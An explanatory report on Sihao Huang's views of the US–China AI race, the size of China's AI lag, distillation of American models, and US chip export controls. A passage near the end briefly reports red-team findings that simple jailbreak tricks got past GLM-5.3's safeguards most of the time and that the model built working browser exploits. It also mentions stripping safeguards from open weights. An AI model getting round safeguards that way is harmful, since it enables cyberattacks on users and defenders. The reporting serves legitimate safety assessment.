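# Sihao Huang on China's AI progress, US chip export controls and Chinese AI safety

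## Who Sihao Huang is and how he sees the US–China AI race

Sihao Huang studies advanced AI chips and Chinese AI policy. The United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI systems, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips these systems depend on. In July 2024, the 80,000 Hours Podcast published an interview with Huang by its host Luisa Rodriguez, which began with the AI race and how the two countries might get out of it. He estimated that Chinese labs were one and a half to two years behind American ones and thought the chip restrictions were slowing them. He said Chinese officials spoke openly about extreme AI risk but had so far given up nothing to reduce it.

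Huang was then a technology and security policy fellow at RAND, an American policy research organisation, and a doctoral student at Oxford. He comes from Guangzhou in southern China, grew up in Singapore and later moved to New York. He started a spacecraft company before studying physics and electrical engineering at MIT, and has worked on the design of quantum processors, according to *Sihao Huang* (2022), a profile by Schwarzman Scholars, the programme that took him to Beijing. He spent the academic year 2022–23 there researching industrial policy, and saw Chinese officials scramble to respond when ChatGPT came out. By 2024 he was also helping to run a track two dialogue on AI, a meeting between Americans and Chinese who do not currently represent their governments, but he would not describe it.

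Huang thus worked both on holding China back and on talking to it, and he had published on each in October 2023. In *China goes on the offensive in the chip war*, in the magazine Foreign Affairs, Huang and Drexel (2023) argued that China was making unexpected progress on advanced processors despite US restrictions, and was also moving to dominate the market for the older chips used in infrastructure and consumer electronics. They wanted tighter controls on the advanced technology. For the older chips, they thought containment impractical and wanted the US and its allies to diversify their sources of supply. Later that month, Huang wrote *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance*, a guest column for the newsletter ChinaTalk, about the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi Jinping had just announced. He thought the initiative showed enough shared worry about dangerous AI to make serious talks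 worthwhile.

A few terms recur in what he says about AI. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. Compute is the computing power, supplied mainly by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Training builds a model from data, and inference is running the finished model for users. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its learned parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. A recent Chinese example is Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, called it the largest open-weight model in the world.

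### Who is racing whom

Huang thought there was a race, but that its participants saw different rivals. National security officials in Washington wanted powerful AI to come first from an accountable democracy, a motive he endorsed. Engineers in places like Shenzhen were anxious and working hard to catch up with the United States, and the Chinese government wanted to win. Engineers at the US labs hardly thought about China. He guessed that the average engineer at Google DeepMind didn't wake up worrying about Baidu's or Alibaba's benchmark scores, because the rivals who mattered were nearby at Anthropic and OpenAI. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, described the same split sixteen months later in Chivvis and Kahl's *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment podcast. He said people in Silicon Valley ask which company will win, while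 people in Washington ask which country will.

Huang saw reckless development as the biggest harm of the race, with each side cutting corners on safety and releasing systems before society could adapt to them. He recalled the film *Oppenheimer*, in which the physicists fear their bomb might set off a chain reaction that destroys the world, but have no time to keep rechecking the calculation because the Nazis may be building a bomb too.

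His near-term example was an automated weapon that reacts within a second, where a human needs minutes, but sometimes kills its own users or people nobody meant to hit. Neither country wants such a weapon for its own sake. But if China deploys it, the United States may have to follow or lose its advantage on the battlefield, and the two could then end up fighting when neither had chosen to.

The worst case Huang described in the interview is a nuclear war. He set it around 2040, when AI systems are close to matching people in almost every domain and could start doing AI research themselves. The chips that trained such a system could then run it at vast scale, so events would move very fast once a government or company decided to go ahead. A Chinese leader who saw the United States approaching that decision might conclude that America was about to become dominant for the rest of history, and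 might risk attacking first. Huang said he was outlining a very particular circumstance. It requires strong assumptions about the leader, who would have to prefer nuclear war to permanent inferiority and be willing to risk American retaliation on a forecast about software. Huang's more general point requires much weaker assumptions: sudden upsets in the balance of power make international politics unstable, and AI could produce a very large one.

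### Why both sides race

Huang used the prisoner's dilemma to explain why the two countries don't stop, even if neither wants these outcomes. In this standard case from game theory, two players each choose what is best for themselves, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Huang gave no numbers, so the payoffs below are invented for illustration. The US payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

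| Outcome | No penalty | Penalty of 2 for racing |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| US races alone | 4, 1 | 2, 1 |
| China races alone | 1, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the middle column, if China holds back, the United States gets 3 by also holding back and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better by 1 whatever China does. The same holds for China, so both race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred 3. Better information about the dangers is not enough to change this, since a country that understands the problem still does worse if it alone holds back.

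Huang's remedy was to tie the game to other games. Suppose that whoever races loses 2 in another area, such as trade. Against a restrained rival, racing now yields 2 and restraint 3; against a racing rival, racing yields 0 and restraint 1. Restraint is now better whatever the rival does, so neither side has to rely on the other's goodwill. Any penalty above 1, the gain from racing, would be enough if racing were always detected. If a country can race in secret, a penalty of 2 outweighs that gain on average only when the chance of detection is above one half. This is why Huang put so much weight on verification, meaning ways for each country to check whether the other is training systems above an agreed threshold or with particular capabilities.

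### Three ways out

Coordination of that kind was one of three ways out he described. He wanted the two governments to talk until they shared an understanding of the risks, and to make commitments that would hold if the gap between them ever closed. He was not optimistic about this. He called himself "quite terrified" and pointed out that the first Industrial Revolution gave the world a century or more to adjust and still brought colonial extraction and mass death. He drew hope from the nuclear record, including the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet teams worked together on ways to check nuclear tests.

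Another way out of the race is for the United States to build a lead so large that China cannot compete. Huang said the United States should pursue this, partly through its chip export controls, and he believed the controls had already let Americans regulate and slow down AI without worrying about China catching up. But in the invented payoffs, if China cannot race, the United States still gets 3 for restraint and 4 for racing alone, so a lead removes the fear of falling behind but not the temptation to press on. Huang also said that engineers at US labs were not racing against China, so a wider lead over China gives OpenAI no reason to slow down while Anthropic is close behind. The lead would improve safety only if someone in the United States used it for that purpose.

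The remaining way out, which he thought people underrate, is to convince the competitor that losing would not be so bad. The leading country would make credible promises to share the gains, for instance by committing to distribute any windfall. If, in the numbers above, a country that races alone hands over 1.5 of its payoff, each side ends with 2.5. Restraint is then the better choice as long as the promise is believable, yielding 3 instead of 2.5 against a restrained rival and 2.5 instead of 2 against one that races. Rodriguez asked for a concrete signal that might reassure the Chinese government. Huang talked mostly about giving developing countries fair access to AI and helping them build it into their economies. Those may be good policies, but they would do little to reassure a Chinese official worried about China's own place.

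### Does the first way out block the others?

Chinese officials see the chip controls as hostile, as Huang had documented in his ChinaTalk column. He quoted a Chinese position paper from November 2022 that denounced "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development", and a July 2023 Security Council speech in which China's ambassador accused an unnamed developed country of seeking "technological hegemony". The ambassador meant the United States, and Huang took the complaint to be about its semiconductor controls.

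Not all of the hostility comes from the AI chip rules. Pottinger (2023), a former US deputy national security adviser, quotes a 2020 address in which Xi wanted foreign supply chains to depend more on China, to deter anyone who might cut off supplies. Xi spoke two years before the October 2022 controls, but Washington had already begun restricting Huawei, so the speech doesn't show which side started the hostility. Some dialogue has continued despite the resentment. In the initiative that attacked "technological monopolies", China also called for AI to stay under human control and for joint work against its misuse by terrorists, and a Chinese vice minister attended Britain's AI safety summit weeks after the US tightened its rules in 2023.

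Huang's exits, however, need more than talk. Unlike the penalty in the worked example, the controls fall on China whether its labs are careful or reckless, so they don't change its choice. If every Chinese payoff drops by 2, racing still comes out ahead by 1. To use the controls as a bargaining tool, Washington would have to loosen them in return for restraint it could verify. Verification may also become harder. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Chan (2026) said that the controls have pushed Chinese labs towards domestic chipmakers and a closed development loop without American technology. A verification scheme that relied on American chips could detect little there.

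The conflict with benefit-sharing is more direct. Huang insisted that the controls target dangerous capabilities and are not meant to slow China's economy, but he admitted that the line between harmless and harmful uses is very difficult to draw. The distinction must be hard to see at all from Beijing, and a promise to share the benefits of AI later sounds unconvincing from a government that is withholding the means of making it now. A worse problem is that an American lead that looks permanent provokes the attack in Huang's 2040 scenario, and the dominance strategy aims for roughly that kind of lead. The three exits can still fit together, but only if the promises become believable before the lead becomes decisive. For that moment, Huang suggested an agreement under which several countries would jointly decide whether to go ahead. He did not explain why a country that was clearly winning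 would sign it.

### Is China running the same race?

All of this assumes that China wants to get to general AI first, but Kyle Chan thinks its policymakers do not. In his April 2026 testimony, he describes their goal as using AI to "turbocharge" existing sectors, from factories to health care, and he traces that goal from a 2017 national plan to the more recent "AI Plus" initiative. Planned spending gives his view some support. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. In the US, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

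Chan sees Chinese firms competing hard on other things. They try to get more out of each chip, for example with designs that switch on only part of a model for each piece of text. They also give models away and win users. Downloads of Chinese models have overtaken those of American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese firms are putting AI into machines too. The robot maker Unitree says it built over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a key target of a new $138 billion state venture fund. The state is also trying to build a chip industry that needs no foreign suppliers. Kahl likewise counted several contests, including adoption across the economy, use by governments and spread to other countries, and thought China was either ahead or much closer to the US than at the frontier in almost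 all of them.

Chinese labs' goals are hard to infer from their behaviour, because a lab that lacks the compute or capital for the largest training runs will work on efficiency whatever it would rather do. Chan attributes the Chinese approach partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a shortage of both, and he notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about reaching general AI. If the chip programme succeeds, it may become clear that some of these firms already wanted to join the same race.

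Suppose, though, that Chan is right about the policymakers. In the invented example, China might then get only 2 from racing alone, because being first would not be worth the effort, and it would hold back whenever the United States did. But the American payoffs are unchanged, so the United States still races, and China follows because it gets 2 by joining in and only 1 by standing aside. Both countries still race, but the United States is now the cause, and American restraint would be enough to change the result. Huang's other fears would still apply. Two armies can push each other into hasty automation even if neither cares about general AI, and a country that never meant to race has just as much reason to fear one that is about to win.

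Huang had conceded much of this in 2024. He said many top Chinese labs saw themselves as making consumer products "rather than building God" and were less excited than Silicon Valley, although students at the best universities and the heads of two government-backed labs in Beijing were exceptions. He noticed that scarce chips were going to four or five competing companies, when a state determined to reach the frontier might have pooled them for one big training run. He thought China was strong at deployment, and had himself bought food in a Beijing supermarket by looking at a camera. He could imagine only one route by which China might overtake the US, which he called narrow, and it depended on this strength. If American investment dried up after a disappointing generation of models, profitable everyday uses could keep Chinese research going until it found another path.

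Above all, he warned against treating China as a single actor. At least four government bodies had some claim to lead on AI, and he did not think the leadership had decided how important the technology was. He borrowed a comparison with climate change from Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI governance. In the 1980s and 1990s, official Chinese writing described climate change as a Western excuse for holding back poorer countries. The official position changed after smog settled over Beijing and green industry began to look profitable.

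## How far Chinese AI is behind, and how much the gap matters

Huang's estimate that Chinese AI was one and a half to two years behind came from a single comparison. He told 80,000 Hours that several Chinese models were getting close to the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 by mid-2024, and named Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Zhipu's GLM, Moonshot's Kimi and DeepSeek-V2. He thought OpenAI had trained GPT-4 towards the middle or end of 2022, one and a half to two years earlier.

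The gap is shorter if it is measured from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Counting from then to July 2024 gives 16 months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, which makes the gap 14 months. Huang's count includes the time between GPT-4's training and its release but makes no allowance for the same stage in the Chinese models. Counting from release to release treats both sides alike, and the later measurements below mostly do that.

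His estimate covered only language models. He put China at the frontier in computer vision, citing SenseTime, whose software can follow a person across cameras by clothing or gait without seeing their face. He also distrusted headline benchmark scores. Baidu claimed in 2023 that its Ernie Bot matched GPT-4 on some benchmarks, but users soon found that it did not match GPT-4. A company can tune a model to a particular test or publish only its best scores.

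Huang also thought Chinese researchers could come up with frontier ideas but lacked the means to build on them. A start-up from Tsinghua University had a paper accepted on an idea very similar to the one behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator, two months before Sora appeared. The start-up had worked on images first because they needed less computing power. The four or five companies that divided up China's scarce chips were also cutting prices by 90% or more to undercut each other. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sees China's dozens of capable labs as a strength compared with America's three champions. Splitting the chips makes it harder to build the single best model, but it keeps China's progress from depending on any one company.

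### What Huang expected next

Three of Huang's predictions are specific enough to check. He said China was not closing in on the US and UK "very fast", so a rapid narrowing of the gap would count against him. He thought Chinese labs had enough compute to build GPT-4-level models, but that it was an open question whether they could reach the level of GPT-5 or GPT-6. He also saw only a narrow path for China to take the lead.

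That path requires both the American investment slump and a method from Chinese research that either needs less compute or arrives once China has found another way to get compute. American investment has boomed instead of slumping. A narrower gap alone would not show that China was on this path.

The GPT-5 question is hard to score because Huang had in mind models trained on clusters costing $10 billion or $100 billion. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and, speculatively, that GPT-5's took 6.6 × 10²⁵, only about three times as many. A Chinese lab could therefore match the GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025 without a training run of the size Huang was wondering about.

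### Why the measurements disagree

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it measured how long it had been since the leading US model was no better than the best Chinese model available that day, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was 14 months around the time of Huang's interview, so he was describing the gap near its widest. In this data, which runs to December 2025, every model at the frontier is American.

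CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, using nine benchmarks in five domains. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind, near the level of GPT-5. The results below show the percentage of tasks solved by V4 Pro and by GPT-5.5, the strongest US model in the test.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
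|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 32 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79 | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 96 |
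| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 96 |

CAISI combined these into a single figure using a method from school testing. The method assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and it finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the resulting scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

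In its own report, DeepSeek put the model roughly level with US models only two months old. Nearly all of its disagreement with CAISI comes from the choice of tests. The two models are almost equal at mathematics and far apart on hacking, PortBench and abstract reasoning, none of which DeepSeek had reported. PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, is not public, so no developer can have trained on it. CAISI also chose its tests in advance. It reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, so it probably ran the model properly.

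The eight-month estimate is still open to fair objections. CAISI gives each domain equal weight, so its one hacking benchmark counts as much as all three mathematics contests together. Giving mathematics more weight would have produced a shorter lag with the same models. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's score on the hacking benchmark from a subset of the tasks. It built both that benchmark and PortBench, and outsiders can't rerun PortBench. CAISI is also part of a government that is competing with China, though that is more a reason to want the tests repeated elsewhere than to think them wrong.

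Measures that don't count time give much smaller numbers. Stanford's 2026 AI Index gave a gap of 2.7% on a leaderboard of user preferences, where people vote for the better of two answers. Such leaderboards usually turn votes into chess-style ratings, on which a percentage means little. Suppose the leader is rated 1,500. A rating 2.7% lower is about 40 points behind, so the leader wins roughly 56% of the votes. If every rating were 1,000 points lower, the same votes would give a gap of 8%. Users also tend to ask everyday questions that both models answer well, so votes can be close even when one model is much better at difficult work.

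Other percentages in the news have a similar weakness. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that a Bloomberg Intelligence figure had fallen from 9% to 6% in a month, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% by October. These figures suggest that the gap was closing on the tests used, but they can't be converted into months.

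Epoch AI's later work also seems to show the lag falling, from seven months to four, though some of the drop may come from a change in method. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. This is close to a comparison of China with the US, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier is closed. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* uses a new rule that counts a model as level with the frontier until the frontier is significantly better. With error margins of several points, that is more forgiving than the old one-point rule.

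The lag in months can also be a misleading measure of the gap in ability. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored about 126 at its release, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in June 2024, scored 130. A Chinese model level with GPT-4 that summer was more than a year behind in time but only about four points behind Sonnet. In early 2026, the four-month lag corresponded to eight points. The scores of early models are uncertain, but China seems to have been closing the gap in time without closing it in ability, because the frontier had begun to move much faster.

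CAISI's and Epoch AI's results both put the answer to Huang's open question at April 2026. CAISI placed that month's DeepSeek V4 Pro near GPT-5, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from the same month, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

### Kimi K3 and after

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and for a few days it looked as if the gap had closed. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the American lead was "all but erased", and Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, cited analysts who thought the gap might narrow to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

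They had good evidence. On a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 came third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were 37 and seven days older. It came first in a test of building web pages. It was also at the frontier in writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, a skill that speeds up AI research.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's lag in two ways. It was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's, where its preliminary score of 155.5 fell between those of two OpenAI models from February and March. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which Kimi K3 is very good at, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's index draws on a wider mix of benchmarks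 and adjusts for the difficulty of each. Kimi K3 did badly on difficult mathematics, where it was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. The longer estimate is the better guide to overall ability, and others reached similar ones. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed six months and thought four the minimum. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model's hacking ability significantly below that of the newest frontier models.

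All of these figures measure how long ago the United States had what China has now. How much time a US lead provides depends on how long China will take to match what the United States has today, which can be longer. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview in about March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it in April 2026. This forecast comes from a fitted trend and has a range of roughly nine to 14 months. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected users, so a comparison of publicly available models would leave it out and could understate China's lag.

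Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. In the newest comparison, published on 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that the model had taken 93 days to reach the level of an earlier closed US model, but was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index. The leaders had sped up. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index in November, 14 points above Fable 5, which was released in June (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months. A lag of three to nine months seems right for the end of 2026, with the lower end for coding and the upper end for the hardest tasks. That is well below Huang's estimate but, unless coding matters most,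 no lower than the four-month minimum Epoch AI had already recorded by the end of 2025.

### How much of the catch-up is copying

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lab sends many questions to a rival's model and trains its own to produce similar answers, without needing access to the rival's weights. A looser version uses the stronger model only to grade the weaker one's answers. The White House addressed the problem in a memo in April 2026, and in November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The report added that American firms were helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models.

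If that is right, the lag is a weaker guide to what Chinese labs could do alone, and it may not shrink below some minimum, since a lab can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet. But nobody outside the labs knows how large the effect is. scaling01 notes that Anthropic has repeatedly traced distillation campaigns to Chinese labs and is confident that some of the gains came from distillation, but could not estimate how much. The best clue was that since about autumn 2025 Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index had risen faster than American ones, even though US labs had more compute, data and talent.

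Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would several other things. Labs that follow have an easier job because the leader has already shown which directions work. The index tests skills that are public and easy to train for. And looking only at the two fastest-rising Chinese labs selects the ones whose bets succeeded.

Kimi K3's uneven abilities are another clue. thezvi judged it "somewhat distilled" and probably better at benchmarks than in practical use, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain why it was so weak at hacking. This is plausible because US labs try to stop their models from giving dangerous answers about hacking, which would leave a rival without those answers to learn from. But two months later, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 turned out to be very good at hacking, so Zhipu either got past those refusals or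 developed the skill another way.

Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the reasons Chinese labs may fall further back. The crackdown may also be a better test of how much they rely on copying. If they slow down once they lose access to American models, much of their progress came from copying. But tighter chip rules arrived in the same month, so it will be hard to tell which of the two caused a slowdown.

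### Why a trailing China still matters

Rodriguez asked Huang whether China could be a source of catastrophe if it was years behind. Huang thought it very much could, because a country can have frontier capabilities without developing a frontier model. Meta seemed likely to publish the weights of Llama models at least as capable as GPT-4, and China could run them on its own hardware, remove the safeguards and build them into larger systems. China could also steal weights. Three or four American companies could build frontier models, and Huang doubted that all of them could withstand a determined attack by a state.

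He added that some dangerous systems don't need world-leading compute. Biological design tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, take orders of magnitude less compute to train than the largest language models. A system built for hacking might need only a much narrower set of training data. China could misuse such systems deliberately, or publish them and so allow others to misuse them.

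Huang expected the open models to be American and China to benefit from them. By 2026, however, the leading open-weight models were Chinese. The House committee found that businesses across the American economy already use them and that the United States has no competitive alternative at the price. A Chinese lab's lag is now roughly how long everyone else, including criminals, must wait to download capabilities that only a few American companies had before.

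In hacking, open models have been about half a year behind. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, as Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465*. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a similar figure for GLM-5.3. In April, Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview so that defenders could use it first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. By September, GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The simple tricks they tried got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but Epoch AI's own test supports their findings on what the model can do. Bogaart and colleagues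 describe how GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the same model can help defenders look for holes in their own systems. That helps most where people install fixes quickly. Unlike a company that serves a model from its own computers, a developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw them when someone finds a new way to misuse the model.

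Biology gives weaker support to Huang's point about specialised tools, because the worrying result comes from a general model. According to Huxiu's Chinese translation, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites a virology test on which DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% against a human average of 22.6%. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that training the model took about a fifth of the compute used for GPT-4. Making a virus is much harder than answering questions about one. But R1 was never at the frontier, and Huang's argument applies to any model good enough for the harm in question.

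## Whether US chip export controls work

The US controls cover both advanced chips and the machines that make them. Huang described to 80,000 Hours how Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, found a way around each new limit on chips, and how the US government then added another.

### From lithography machines to the H20

The US government began in about 2018 by targeting individual companies with export controls, above all Huawei. It then worked with the Dutch government to block sales to China of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and they cost about $150 million each, or over $300 million for the newest. The machines fire lasers at droplets of tin tens of thousands of times a second, turning them into plasma that gives off ultraviolet light. Extremely flat mirrors then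 focus the light onto the silicon. Huang said chipmakers pretty much need EUV to go below five nanometres. Nanometre figures are labels for generations of chipmaking, and smaller numbers mean newer generations.

On 7 October 2022 the United States extended the controls to older lithography machines that can still make seven- and five-nanometre chips, and to other tools and chemicals. It also stopped sales of Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100. This limit applied only to chips that were fast at both computing and exchanging data with other chips. A large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links should make a big cluster inefficient. Nvidia therefore kept the computing speed and slowed the links. Its A800 exchanged 400 gigabytes a second, compared with the A100's 600, and the H800 was a similar modification of the H100. Chinese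 engineers built efficient clusters anyway, and DeepSeek and Alibaba trained models near the level of GPT-4 on H800s.

In October 2023 the US stopped using link speed as a test and limited chips' computing power instead, which ended sales of both chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which computes far more slowly than the H100 but has faster memory.

### Two ways to measure a chip

The 2023 rules measure chips by total processing performance and performance density. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. A chip that does 16-bit operations can usually do twice as many 8-bit ones, so the multiplication gives the same result for both. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the area of the processing silicon in square millimetres. It stops a manufacturer from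 splitting a powerful chip into small ones that each stay under the limit on total processing performance.

Nvidia's published figures give these results:

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 989 | 148 |
| Total processing performance (× 16) | 15,824 | 2,368 |
| Silicon area (mm²) | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 |

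The rules covered every chip with a total of 4,800 or more, and some weaker chips depending on their density. Chips with a total below 2,400 and a density below 3.2 were not covered. The H20 was just below both limits.

The H20 can still be good at inference because generating text depends heavily on how fast the chip can read its memory. With a 70-billion-parameter model that fills 70 gigabytes, the chip has to read every parameter from memory to produce each token (a word or part of one). That takes the H100 21 milliseconds and the H20 17.5. The arithmetic takes the H20 only about half a millisecond, so for a single user the H20 is about a fifth faster, although it has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power.

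In training, the chip processes thousands of tokens at once, so it uses each parameter thousands of times after reading it. Most of the time then goes to arithmetic, which takes the H20 almost seven times as long as the H100. Serving many users at once also reuses the parameters. In this example, arithmetic becomes the H20's bottleneck at around 37 simultaneous users, ignoring the extra memory each conversation needs.

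Huang warned that the line between harmless and dangerous uses moves as methods change. It has since moved, because labs now train models partly by having them write and grade long answers, which is largely inference.

### What Huang concluded

Huang thought the controls had a measurable effect. When he talked to engineers in Beijing in mid-2023, labs were combining old and new Nvidia processors with Huawei chips and even gaming graphics cards. They had to rewrite drivers to make these work together, and the systems crashed every few days. A year later the chip shortage had eased, mostly thanks to Nvidia chips that the labs had stockpiled or that the rules still allowed.

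Huang guessed that smugglers had brought tens of thousands more A100s and H100s, worth close to $1 billion, into China, and warned that the margin of error was large. China also made its own processors, but with seven-nanometre technology, which others had introduced in 2018. The best of them resembled the A100. China's output of wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) at seven nanometres or better was roughly a tenth to a hundredth of the rest of the world's.

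He expected that shortage to last for the next few years, because Chinese factories depended on machines they had imported before the rules tightened. He thought China could probably make advanced chips in 2030 or later, with its own EUV machines or by some other route. Developing EUV had cost the West perhaps $10 billion to $20 billion, far less than the roughly $500 billion he gave for the Apollo programme. But China would also need the companies that make the mirrors, the machines that polish them, and the bearings in those machines. With about a sixth of America's income per head, China would be reproducing the work of several rich economies.

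China's national chip fund had put in more than $100 billion, but money alone had not been enough, and some local projects went badly wrong. The city of Wuhan lost between $2 billion and $8 billion on a chip factory whose founders, as Huang remembered it, included an alcohol dealer and someone with only a primary school education. Beijing responded with arrests and then an even larger fund. Huang concluded that the United States would have to keep revising the controls as China changed its approach.

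### What Washington and Beijing did next

In April 2025 Washington tightened the controls by requiring a licence to export the H20 chip to China, which in effect banned it. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Washington lifted the restriction in July, and Beijing then restricted H20 imports itself.

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the H100's processing power and faster memory. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the January rule under which officials decide licence applications case by case, where they had previously presumed they would refuse them. A seller must show that the total processing power it exports to China is less than half of what it ships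 to American customers for use in the United States. A US laboratory must test the chips before export, and a 25% tariff on chips that pass through the country gives the government a share of the sales.

China was again reluctant. Its customs service reportedly stopped clearing H200s, and officials told companies not to buy them unless necessary. Sellers still requested licences for 3.4 million chips, and Washington approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The records label these licences "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they don't show how many chips arrived.

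Chinese companies could also rent banned chips in other countries. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July 2026 that Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300, a newer chip than the H200, in Thailand, probably to train its models. He also said the company had acquired servers containing the chip, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

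The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), responded in November with a rule meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the controls. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined total processing performance of 12 million. That is about 760 H100s, far too few for a frontier training run. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

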